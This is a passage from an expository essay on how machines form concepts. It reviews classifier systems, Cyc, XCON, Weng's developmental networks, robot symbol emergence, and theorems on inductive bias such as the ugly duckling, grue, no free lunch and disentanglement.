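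Holland's classifier systems use if-then rules, as expert systems do, but generate them automatically. A typical condition is a string such as `1#0`, which the system compares with a string of detector readings. The `#` matches either value, so its position determines which situations the rule groups together, and the system learns these concept boundaries itself.

Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe two learning processes. A genetic algorithm combines parts of successful rules to make new ones, and a "bucket brigade" passes credit back to earlier rules that led to a reward. Suppose rule A leads to rule B, both start with a strength of 100, and each passes 10% of its strength to whatever came before it. In the first round, A passes back 10 and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100. B also receives 50 from the environment and ends at 140. In the second round, A passes back another 10 but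 receives 14 from B, so it rises to 104 without ever receiving a reward directly.

The rules form hierarchies. A broad rule for "moving object" can stay in place while experience adds a narrower one for "insect". This resembles McCarthy's defaults with exceptions, but no person has to write the exceptions. New rules don't disturb well-practised behaviour, because they have to compete with strong old ones.

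Researchers applied classifier systems to poker, gas pipelines and models of the stock market. Forrest and Mitchell regard them as a forerunner of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, and note that other such methods are now more popular. People still chose the detectors. If no detector responds to fluid loss, no arrangement of 0, 1 and `#` can describe it.

### Brooks and Dreyfus

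Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that symbolic programs looked more capable than they were because researchers had already done the hard part, which was deciding what to leave out. He called this abstraction and considered it the essence of intelligence. "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) uses the standard problem of a person who wants to reach a banana and has a chair to stand on. Researchers gave the program a few statements, such as that a person can stand on a chair, and never a photograph of the room. They left out the chair's colour, its material and everything else that didn't help solve the problem.

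Laboratory robots with cameras often had the same kind of help. One MIT system used a camera to view a stack of white wooden blocks against a black background, then built a copy of it. Its programs could not have handled curved objects, rough surfaces or ordinary lighting. MYCIN also had help, since a doctor examined the patient and typed in the findings.

Brooks instead built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. The robot doesn't need a correct central model of the world to keep moving. However, engineers designed and wired these layers by hand, so the robots are better evidence against detailed symbolic models than against hand-crafting.

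Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper. This is a fair point against Brooks, but the setting matters. In an operating system, the programmer has already defined the boundary between a file and a folder, and an agent doesn't have to interpret photographs.

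The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more basic objection. He argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconscious ones, so there may be no rules for a programmer to collect. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes the version he published with Stuart Dreyfus, in which they blame the failure of symbolic AI on the false assumption "that there must be a theory of every domain". If they are right, defaults and probabilities won't help with everyday life, because there are no rules to attach them to.

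### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down, by hand and in logic, the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat's (1995) examples include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

According to Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), staff read ordinary texts and looked for knowledge the writer had assumed. If a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't to tell what "its" refers to. A staff member would generalise this as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads", check it against what Cyc already contained, and enter it as true by default. When a new statement contradicted an old one, staff usually assigned the two to different contexts, such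 as different years.

General rules greatly reduced the number of statements Cyc's staff had to write. They would have needed about a hundred million statements to record separately that moose aren't mice, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they connected the program to the biological classification and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

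Even so, the job turned out to be very large. In 1986 Lenat expected to need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Lenat and Marcus put the result at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years, and *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary reposted by PlanetKR, gives more than 25 million rules. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about ten minutes per rule, which is remarkably quick. The problem was the number of rules, which Lenat had underestimated by a factor of at least 50, and it's not clear that 25 million is enough.

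Cyc was also slow to reason with the knowledge it contained. Its logical language could express nested beliefs and hopes, but general-purpose reasoning in such an expressive language is extremely slow. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When it was too slow in a new application, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner. Lenat admits that the general theorem prover, used only when no special method applied, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team turned it off without losing anything.

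Cyc found customers. According to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer infrastructure, and the Cleveland Clinic experimented with it in medical research. But these were specialised uses, and few researchers outside the company adopted it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its outside reception "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed.

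Later writers disagree mainly about what to conclude from Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" whose main lesson was that logic alone isn't enough. Yuxi Liu, in an essay excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the cost at $200 million and judges the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, thinks machines still need to represent and reason about common sense, though not by plugging in Cyc as it stands.

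Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, still want an open community to build a large, modular body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. They list elaboration tolerance among the standards for judging it. But they acknowledge that AI has since become much better at many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including translation and language understanding, largely through neural networks and simpler databases of facts about people, places and things.

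This outcome fits Dreyfus's objection but doesn't prove it, because Cyc was slow and closed as well as incomplete, and outsiders had little chance to see how it handled situations its staff hadn't foreseen. The outcome is much stronger evidence against the idea that machines could get everyday knowledge only if people wrote it down for them. Language models learned a great deal of it from text, even if nobody can extract it from them as a list.

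### XCON, Deep Blue and the cost of upkeep

Some hand-crafted systems worked well for years. XCON, which began as a research program called R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical order had about 90 components, and XCON worked out which cables, cabinets and drivers they needed and how everything fitted together. DEC claimed that XCON saved it about $40 million a year by preventing mistakes, according to course notes from the University of Auckland.

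XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules per working day. Adding one rule can alter when others apply, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, though most pairs never interact. DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it.

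This failure differs from MYCIN's. MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera because its rules included no concept of what the disease would do during treatment, and tidying those rules would not have changed the advice. XCON had the concepts it needed as long as DEC kept paying people to update them. New products required new concepts, but DEC designed or bought those products itself, so it could describe them before the first order arrived. Critics of symbolic AI often call both problems brittleness, although only a missing concept makes a system fail without warning.

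IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had almost no upkeep problem because the rules of chess hardly ever change. It searched more than 100 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 features, most of them designed by engineers and chess experts. Those features surely left things out, but Deep Blue could use the exact rules of chess to look several moves ahead, and this search often exposed dangers that the scoring missed. The hand-made features didn't break down, but programs with learned scoring have since become much stronger, which shows that they weren't the best available.

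Weng and colleagues exempt man-made settings such as chess and computer orders from their claim. Chaudhri and colleagues give income tax as another case where hand-written knowledge still works well. Proof assistants, which check mathematical arguments step by step, are a further example. Tax law is already a set of written rules, and the legislature announces its changes, so a tax program needs regular and expensive updates but seldom has to handle a category its programmers haven't been told about.

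## Developmental networks: learning concepts from sensors and effectors

Cyc's staff wrote down everyday concepts by hand, and even Holland's learned rules depended on detectors that people had chosen. Weng designed the developmental network so that a machine would form its own concepts from what it senses and does. A person writes the general learning program without knowing what tasks the machine will face.

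### Three zones

Weng divides the network into three zones. The sensory zone, X, holds the latest signals from the sensors. The motor zone, Z, holds the signals that go to the wheels or other effectors. The internal zone, Y, lies between them. Weng calls Y "skull-closed" because a teacher can put an object in front of the camera, or impose an action by setting Z, but can't set a neuron in Y or give it a meaning.

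Z is an input as well as an output. Y receives the current pattern in Z and the new sensory signals, so Z also serves as a record of what the machine is doing. Weng uses motor neurons for abstract concepts too, such as an object's type or price, reasoning that people express the concepts they learn through some action.

Between 2008 and 2013, Weng's group built seven versions of the first network, DN-1, and called them Where-What Networks. Their motor zones have separate areas for an object's location, its type and, in later versions, its apparent size. If no motor neuron is active, a trained network picks out any learned object from a cluttered scene and reports its location and type. If a location neuron is already active, the network names the object at that place. If a type neuron is active, the network gives the location of that kind of object. Suppressing the active type neuron lets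 the runner-up win, which moves attention to another object.

### One update, in two dimensions

To see how learning works, reduce the delivery robot to two light sensors and two motor neurons, one for driving and one for stopping. Each neuron in Y has a list of weights v for the sensory input x, and another list u for the motor input z. Its match with the current situation is

match = ½ [ (v · x) / (‖v‖ ‖x‖) + (u · z) / (‖u‖ ‖z‖) ]

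where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Each fraction is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a perfect match scores 1. Dividing by the lengths removes overall brightness, which means that the readings (4, 3) and (8, 6) count as the same.

Suppose that Y has two neurons, and each has fired once:

| Neuron | Sensory weights | Motor weights | What the teacher made the robot do next |
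|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0), driving | Drive |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0), driving | Stop |

The robot is driving when its sensors read (4, 3), which is (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. Neuron A scores ½(0.8 + 1) = 0.9 and neuron B scores ½(0.6 + 1) = 0.8. Neuron A scores higher, so only A fires.

The next step depends on whether 0.9 is close enough. Weng and colleagues compare the winning match with a threshold, which comes from a "handcrafted lookup table" that controls how fast the network grows. If the threshold is 0.85, A learns from the new reading. On a neuron's nth firing, the rule is

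v ← ((n − 1)/n) v + (1/n) x̂

where x̂ is the scaled reading. This is A's second firing, so its sensory weights move to the average of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which is (0.9, 0.3). The motor weights follow the same rule and stay at (1, 0). Neuron B didn't fire and keeps its old weights. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. On a neuron's first firing, n = 1 and the first term disappears, so its random starting weights have no lasting effect.

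If the threshold is 0.95, the network instead adds a neuron C, which stores (0.8, 0.6) exactly, and leaves A unchanged. It can keep adding neurons up to the maximum its designer set. After that, every new reading updates an existing neuron.

The threshold matters if the reading came from an obstacle. One more update carries the result from Y to Z, where the teacher now imposes "stop". Each motor neuron also keeps an average, in this case of the Y patterns that came just before it fired. In the network with neuron C, "stop" has followed B once and C once. The next time the sensors read (4, 3), C fires and the robot stops.

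In the network without C, "drive" has followed only A, while "stop" has followed A once and B once. When A fires again, "drive" scores a perfect 1 and "stop" scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the robot keeps driving even though the teacher has just shown it the right answer. Repeating the lesson doesn't help in this tiny network, because the score for "stop" gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. Both robots had the same lessons, but only one could learn to stop, because of a number in a hand-written table.

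### Two guarantees and their conditions

If the threshold is very close to 1 and there are enough neurons, each neuron in Y stores one pairing of a state with an input, and its links to Z store what comes next. One cell of a finite automaton's lookup table contains the same information. The delivery robot's hand-written table had six cells, so a network could reproduce it with six neurons and one demonstration per cell. Weng proves that, with enough neurons and correct patterns in X and Z during teaching, DN-1 learns each transition of any finite automaton from a single demonstration and then makes no errors on it. He extends the result to Turing machines, the standard model of general-purpose computing, because the controller of a Turing machine is equivalent to a finite automaton.

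The guarantee covers only the transitions that someone has demonstrated, which can be a small share of the possible ones. In a language experiment in Weng's 2020 article, the network learned 1,862 English and French sentences containing 2,338 different words, and a teacher gave it the same meaning state for equivalent sentences in either language. The full lookup table would have had about 46.6 million cells, of which the lessons covered 10,202, or 0.02%. The network made no errors on clean input, and it still recognised about 98% of the states when noise made up 40% of the signal.

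That is good resistance to noise, but the theorem doesn't cover the other 99.98% of the table. Many of those cells are word sequences nobody would ever say. In any of them, the neuron with the nearest stored pattern wins, whether or not its next state is right.

The second guarantee is the maximum-likelihood theorem for DN-2, which Weng and colleagues prove under three conditions. The network uses each input once and then discards it, teachers supervise only X and Z, and the designer's settings, including the growth table and the maximum number of neurons, stay fixed. The proof relies on the averaging rule. For many common distributions, including the bell curve, the average of a sample is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true mean. A neuron that averages the inputs it has won therefore has the maximum-likelihood weights for those inputs.

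By this standard, the optimal sensory weights for neuron A are (0.9, 0.3) when the threshold is 0.85. With those weights, the robot drives at the obstacle even in a place where it has had a lesson, and it has had no lessons in new places. Weng and colleagues say they can't guarantee the best teaching schedule, and Weng adds that the learning environment and the number of neurons need not be the best possible.

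### What DN-2 adds

In its basic form, DN-1 matches whole patterns. If the shadows on a path move, the match gets worse even though the path is the same. DN-2's neurons can ignore parts of the input.

The network has seven types of internal neuron, one for each combination of X, Y and Z that a neuron can take input from. Some respond only to the image, and others combine the outputs of other internal neurons with the current action. Several can fire at once, which lets the network represent more situations with the same number of neurons. For example, ten neurons of a single type, with one winner, can represent ten situations, while five neurons of each of two types, with one winner per type, can represent 25.

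DN-2 also changes which neurons compete. In DN-1 the designer fixes the groups of competing neurons, while in DN-2 each neuron has its own set of competitors, which changes with experience. The network records which other neurons tend to be active while a given neuron is silent, and those with above-average scores become its competitors. Groups of neurons that detect different features can then form without a designer deciding how many groups to have.

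DN-2 keeps the pruning method that Weng's group had used in the sixth Where-What Network. For each connection, the network keeps a running average of the gap between the connection's weight and the incoming signal. It divides this by the average gap across all the neuron's connections to get a ratio r. With Weng's default limits, connections with r below 1.0 keep their full strength, those above 1.5 drop out, and those in between are multiplied by (1.5 − r)/0.5, so a connection with r = 1.25 loses half its weight.

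Weng and colleagues illustrate pruning with a robot turning left along a path. If the left edge of the road appears in the middle of the image, the robot should steer slightly to the right. Low-level neurons detect short edges in the image, including those of both the road and shadows. A higher-level neuron connects these edges with the teacher's steering. Each time this situation recurs, the road edge is in roughly the same position, but the shadows differ.

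Suppose the average gap is 0.05 for a road-edge connection and 0.25 for a shadow connection. If the neuron has only these two, their mean is 0.15 and the ratios are 0.33 and 1.67, so the network keeps the first and cuts the second without anyone specifying that shadows are irrelevant. Images of the weights in a network trained outdoors show the same effect. After pruning, the higher-level neurons' connections are concentrated on road edges.

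But pruning removes what varies, which isn't always the same as what is irrelevant. If a building casts the same shadow during every lesson, the shadow's edge is as stable as the road's, so pruning may not remove it. Weng and colleagues trained their outdoor network between 2.15 and 3.30 pm on 5 and 6 August 2017, when the sun would have been in much the same position on both days.

The new mechanisms also mean that the proof about finite automata does not apply to DN-2. That proof assumes one type of internal neuron and a single winner, and DN-2 has neither. Weng and colleagues' new proof covers maximum likelihood, but not error-free learning of automata.

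### On a university campus

The outdoor network ran on a mobile phone, with images from a separate stereo camera and directions from Google. Its main output was one of six actions: left, slightly left, forward, slightly right, right or stop. The edge detectors learned first, from 3,051 samples, and then 500 higher-level neurons learned from another 1,492.

Weng and colleagues tested the network on campus routes it hadn't learned, although the roads, bushes and obstacles were similar. Over 1,155 steps, it deviated from the user's intention 62 times (5.4%) in ways it could recover from. It also made nine unrecoverable errors (0.8%), in which it got stuck or hit something.

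These are low rates for a small network with only a few thousand training samples. However, "forward" accounts for 560 of the 1,155 steps, so many of the decisions were probably easy. The nine errors fell in four of the 18 route sections, and in each of those four the network had at least one failure it couldn't recover from. Weng and colleagues don't report how any other system did on the same routes.

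They attribute most of the errors to obstacles missing from the training, such as bicycles in the middle of the lane and people on skateboards, and expect more training and a larger network to solve the problem. Their table only weakly supports this explanation. It links two of the nine errors to an untrained obstacle and three to "overturn", which apparently means turning too far, and gives no cause for the other four. The network also got through five other sections with untrained obstacles without an unrecoverable error. Ordinary steering may therefore have been more of a problem than the paper suggests, and untrained obstacles less.

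Weng and colleagues froze the weights before testing, so the network couldn't learn from its mistakes. The results are therefore evidence that a learned representation can carry over to similar new routes, but they don't test Weng's more important claim that a developmental machine can repair its own gaps by continuing to learn.

### In a maze

The second experiment used 15 simulated agents in a maze of square blocks. A teacher first taught each agent seven skills, such as going round an obstacle or turning left when the GPS arrow pointed left. The agent then learned two routes to the same destination by chaining these skills. Route 1 had five subtasks and route 2 had three. Finally, the agent had to compare the costs of the two routes without moving, announce its choice and carry it out.

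Weng and colleagues repeated the tests with increasing noise in the GPS signal and the other sensors. The table gives the number of agents, out of 15, that succeeded:

| Test | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, chaining skills | 15 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Route 1, blurred GPS | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Route 2, chaining skills | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Route 2, blurred GPS | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
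| Planning | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The rows add up to 55 successes out of 75 at 10% noise and 30 at 20%. (The published total for 20% is 32, and neither of the published percentages for these two columns fits the counts.)

All the agents coped with 5% noise, but none could plan at 20%. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to route 1 being harder, but its length can't be the whole reason. If every subtask had the same chance of success, two successes in 15 on this five-part route would imply a chance of about 67% per subtask. Only four or five agents would then have completed the three-part route, but all 15 did. Some of the skills in route 1 must have been much more sensitive to noise than others.

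### With speech sounds

The third experiment compared DN-1 and DN-2 at recognising the 44 phonemes, or basic speech sounds, of standard British English. The sound first went through a hand-designed model of the inner ear, which measured 11 frequencies at ten phases, and a volume level, for each 40-millisecond slice. DN-2 grew 1,300 internal neurons and DN-1 grew 1,400.

| Test | DN-1 error | DN-2 error |
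|---|---|---|
| Training recordings again | 1.96% | 0% |
| Half new recordings, first set | 10.62% | 1.53% |
| Half new recordings, second set | 6.56% | 2.25% |
| Half new recordings, third set | 4.53% | 1.68% |

Weng and colleagues report average errors of 5.92% for DN-1 and 1.37% for DN-2, but these averages include the test on the training data. Without that test, the averages are 7.24% and 1.82%. Half the recordings in the other three tests also came from the training data, on which DN-2 had made no errors. If all its mistakes were on the new half, its error rate there was about 3.6%. DN-2 is still clearly better than DN-1. But the new recordings came from the same environment as the old ones, so the tests don't show how either network would do in a noisier room.

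### What people still decide

People drew many of the boundaries in these experiments. The maze agents had seven lines of sight rather than camera images, and the program coded the nearest thing on each line as open, obstacle or wall. The designers assigned eight motor neurons to skills and two sets of 15 to the costs of the routes. They also had the teacher demonstrate the comparison for all 169 pairs of costs from 1 to 13. An agent taught this way can compare costs without having formed any general concept of "less than".

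In the phoneme test, a teacher labelled the sounds and the volume levels. But another group of 800 motor neurons, which tracked the stage within each sound, had no labels. Patterns formed there through learning and gave the network context for its next decision. This is probably the best example in the three experiments of a useful concept that nobody defined.

Weng and colleagues would reply that only Y has to be free of hand-crafted concepts. X and Z depend on the machine's body, much as an animal's eyes and muscles depend on its species. They extend this argument to planning, where the programmer defines what counts as thinking or speaking, and they compare these definitions to the agent's DNA. The network learns only when to switch between thinking and speaking.

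This is a reasonable reply for cameras and wheels, which an engineer can choose without knowing the task. It is much less convincing for a motor neuron that stands for "cost 7", or for a sensor that already classifies what it detects as walls or obstacles. The maze agents also fail to meet the stricter standard in Weng's 2020 article, which requires a machine to use "natural" signals, such as pixel values, and not hand-made features or class labels.

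A distinction missing from X is as harmful as one missing from Y. The rules of the maze require the agent to stop at a purple traffic light, but its vision code has no value for a light. A light must therefore share a code with something else, and by the argument about shared codes, no learning in Y can separate the two. Weng and colleagues' reply may keep DN-2 within their definition of an emergent representation, but the designer's omissions still limit what the machine can learn.

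### Concepts from handling objects and from talking

The teachers who train Weng's networks already know the concepts they teach. Researchers in symbol emergence in robotics study how categories can form without labels, and how a community comes to share words for them. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) separates one machine's internal representations from the symbol system a society uses, and places Weng's contrast between symbolic and emergent models on the internal side. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* criticises Harnad's grounding problem for treating internal representations and a society's symbol system as the same thing. The meaning of a word can change over time and differ between communities, so connecting fixed tokens to a camera would not be enough.

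Taniguchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomoaki Nakamura's group in which a robot explored household objects. The robot photographed each object from many directions, grasped it several times with pressure sensors in its hand, and shook it to hear its sound. A program grouped similar measurements within each sense and counted how often each kind occurred. It then searched for categories that made the observed combinations of sights, sounds and touches most probable. This method came from software that sorts documents into topics by the words they contain.

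The robot had no category labels, but its groups were similar to those that people make. With such categories, a robot can also use one sense to predict another, such as how an object will sound from how it looks. The researchers had to set the number of categories in the first version, but a later version estimated it from the data. The objects may partly explain the robot's success. People make bottles to be held and poured from, so objects that share a name also tend to look and feel alike.

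Categories that form inside one robot are private, so researchers use a naming game to let agents share them. Two agents look at the same object from different positions. The speaker proposes a word, and the listener compares how probable its own internal state is under that word and under its current word. If the proposed word makes the state at least as probable, the listener accepts it. Otherwise, the listener accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values. For example, if the state has probability 0.2 under the proposed word and 0.5 under the current one, the chance of acceptance is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The agents never exchange images or internal states, and nobody tells them whether a word is correct.

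Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, tried this with scans of ten textured objects. Each agent first learned its own image encoding, which stayed fixed during the game. Over ten runs, the agents agreed on words more often, and sorted the objects more accurately, than agents that accepted every proposal or never communicated. A centralised method with access to both agents' states reached even higher agreement on words. The model assumes that both agents attend to the same object and that the world divides into a finite number of categories. The researchers didn't test it on new objects.

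Agents can also build a shared code when their vision differs, as Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, found with about 118,000 photographs. Their agents exchanged sequences of five tokens, which had no meaning at the start. The researchers then tested each agent on the other's sequences, using photographs that neither had seen during the game. In one test, the agent had an image and had to choose the matching sequence from ten. In the other, it had a sequence and had to choose the matching image from ten:

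| Agents' vision networks | Correct sequence chosen for an image | Correct image chosen for a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Moderately different | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Moderately different, no communication | 27.0% | 9.8% |
| Very different | 59.0% | 35.5% |

The listener's ability to reject proposals was essential. When moderately different agents accepted every proposal, they ended up with an average of only 3.5 distinct sequences, compared with about 91 in the normal game. They agreed with each other, but mostly by using the same few sequences for everything. Accuracy fell to 52.8% for choosing sequences and 15.8% for choosing images.

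Ochiai and colleagues chose the 100-token vocabulary, the sequence length and the vision networks, which other researchers had already trained. The boundaries between the shared concepts came from the game but depended heavily on what both agents could see. Agents with very different vision shared fewer sequences, and each sequence covered a broader mix of objects. Given an image, the first agent also chose the second agent's sequence for it more often (70.3% of the time) than the second chose the first's (47.7%).

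## Whether any learner can do without built-in distinctions

People gave every agent in these experiments something to start with, such as fixed motor areas, a limited vocabulary or a pre-trained vision network. Better engineering could remove some of this help but not all, because a learner with no built-in preferences can't generalise from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't. Philosophers and mathematicians have reached this conclusion through several different arguments. Whether people must therefore draw the boundaries of a machine's concepts is a separate question.

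### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that having many properties in common does not make two things similar if every property counts equally.

Suppose the delivery robot can meet three things: an open path, a glass panel and a brick wall. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each of them, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same things. Each thing can be in or out, so there are 2³ = 8 predicates:

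| Predicate | Open path | Glass panel | Brick wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of nothing | No | No | No |
| Passable | Yes | No | No |
| Made of glass | No | Yes | No |
| Made of brick | No | No | Yes |
| Lets light through | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not made of glass | Yes | No | Yes |
| True of everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The glass and the wall share two predicates, "solid" and "true of everything". The glass and the path also share two, as do the path and the wall. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of each of the others. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

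A measure of similarity therefore has to weight some predicates more than others. If "solid" counts five times as much as any other predicate, the glass and the wall score 6 and the other pairs score 2. If "lets light through" gets the extra weight instead, the glass is grouped with the open path, and the robot drives into the glass. Counting predicates can't show which weighting is right.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) sets the weights without picking out any predicate by name. It represents each predicate as a program that outputs the set of things the predicate is true of, and gives a program p of |p| bits the weight e^(−β|p|). At β = 0 all programs count equally, so the ugly duckling theorem applies again. At β = ln 2 each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit predicate counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. But a program's length depends on the programming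 language, so a language with a short word for "not made of glass" would give different similarities.

### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already found a similar problem in predictions. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. If the date is 1 January 2036, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colors for an emerald first examined in 2036.

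Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since the same can be true of "green". He defined "bleen" as blue before the date and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2036, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

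Goodman thought that people rely on "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions. This does not much help a machine that has made no predictions yet. A designer also cannot ban all predicates like grue, because some of them are correct. A self-driving car that has only driven in France has equal evidence for "traffic keeps right" and "traffic keeps right in France and left in Britain". The second rule, which the car would need in Britain, has the same form as grue, with a border in place of the date.

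### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of problem into a set of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose the robot has found that it can climb steps of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres but not steps of 8, 9 and 10. It has yet to meet steps of 2.5 and 8.5 centimetres. One learner copies the answer from the nearest known step, and a contrary learner gives the opposite answer. There are four ways the new steps could turn out:

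| 2.5 cm step | 8.5 cm step | Nearest-step learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable | Passable | 1 right | 1 right |
| Passable | Blocked | 2 right | 0 right |
| Blocked | Passable | 0 right | 2 right |
| Blocked | Blocked | 1 right | 1 right |
| **Average** | | **1 right** | **1 right** |

Any other rule would also average one right answer out of two. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output.

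In one example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits the data, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples.

The theorem averages over all these functions, giving each equal probability. In effect, each input's answer is drawn at random, independently of the others, so knowing the answers for steps of 2.4 and 2.6 centimetres doesn't help predict the answer for 2.5. With real steps, it does help. If the second row of the table has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the expected number of right answers is 1.96 for the nearest-step learner and 0.04 for the contrary learner.

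Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. A learner's expected performance depends on how well its way of generalising matches the probabilities of the problems it meets. However, it isn't enough to point out that real problems are not all equally likely, because the contrary learner would win if the third row had the 97%.

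Even testing methods on fresh data depends on such a match. In cross-validation, researchers hold back some data and choose the method that does best on it. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that does worst would work equally well. Wolpert notes that scientists never argue about this bias, though they argue about nearly every other one.

Past experience can't supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single observation and apply the same count. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, a long record of successes with simple rules is no evidence about whether they will work on the next problem.

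### What unlabelled data can reveal

A camera image depends on hidden factors, such as an object's position and the brightness of the light. In the 2010s many researchers hoped that a network could recover such factors from unlabelled images, with one internal number for each. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

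Suppose that position a and brightness b vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v also follow that bell curve and are independent of each other. For any program that draws images from a and b, there is another that starts from u and v, converts them back to a and b, and then draws in the same way. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so no quantity of unlabelled images can show which pair is the real one. If a network learned u and v, changing either one would both move the object and change the light.

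The theorem also covers other distributions of independent factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

Later researchers worked out what extra information would break the tie. One source is time. Suppose that the position changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, while the brightness flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. Then a and b are still uncorrelated across frames, but the correlation between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Only the real factors stay independent over time. (If both changed at the same rate, the correlation would be zero and the tie would remain.)

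Interventions can also help. If someone dims the lamp without changing the object, b changes by itself, whereas u and v both change. A learner can also use two views of one scene to separate what the images share from what differs.

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, showed that many of these methods rely on the researcher knowing that something stays the same across certain groups of data, and train the representation to reflect that. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that ordinary training on class labels can also recover hidden factors, given certain assumptions about how the data arise. But their guarantee holds only up to a linear transformation, such as the one that turns a and b into u and v.

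A robot is well placed to use this extra information. Its camera records images in order, its movements change the scene, and it can look at an object from several sides. It could learn without being told that height is a separate factor, but that wouldn't determine the height at which a step becomes a kerb.

### From a bias to a boundary

All these results show that a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. They don't show that the bias has to be defined in terms of concepts such as kerbs or glass, or that a person has to write it.

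The robot's hand-written program sets the boundary of `kerb` at 4 centimetres. The nearest-step learner sets it halfway between the highest step the robot has climbed and the lowest one that stopped it, which is 5.5 centimetres. Suppose the company fits larger wheels, and the robot now climbs steps of up to 9 centimetres and fails at 13. After retraining, the learned boundary moves to 11 centimetres, while the hand-written one stays at 4 until somebody edits it.

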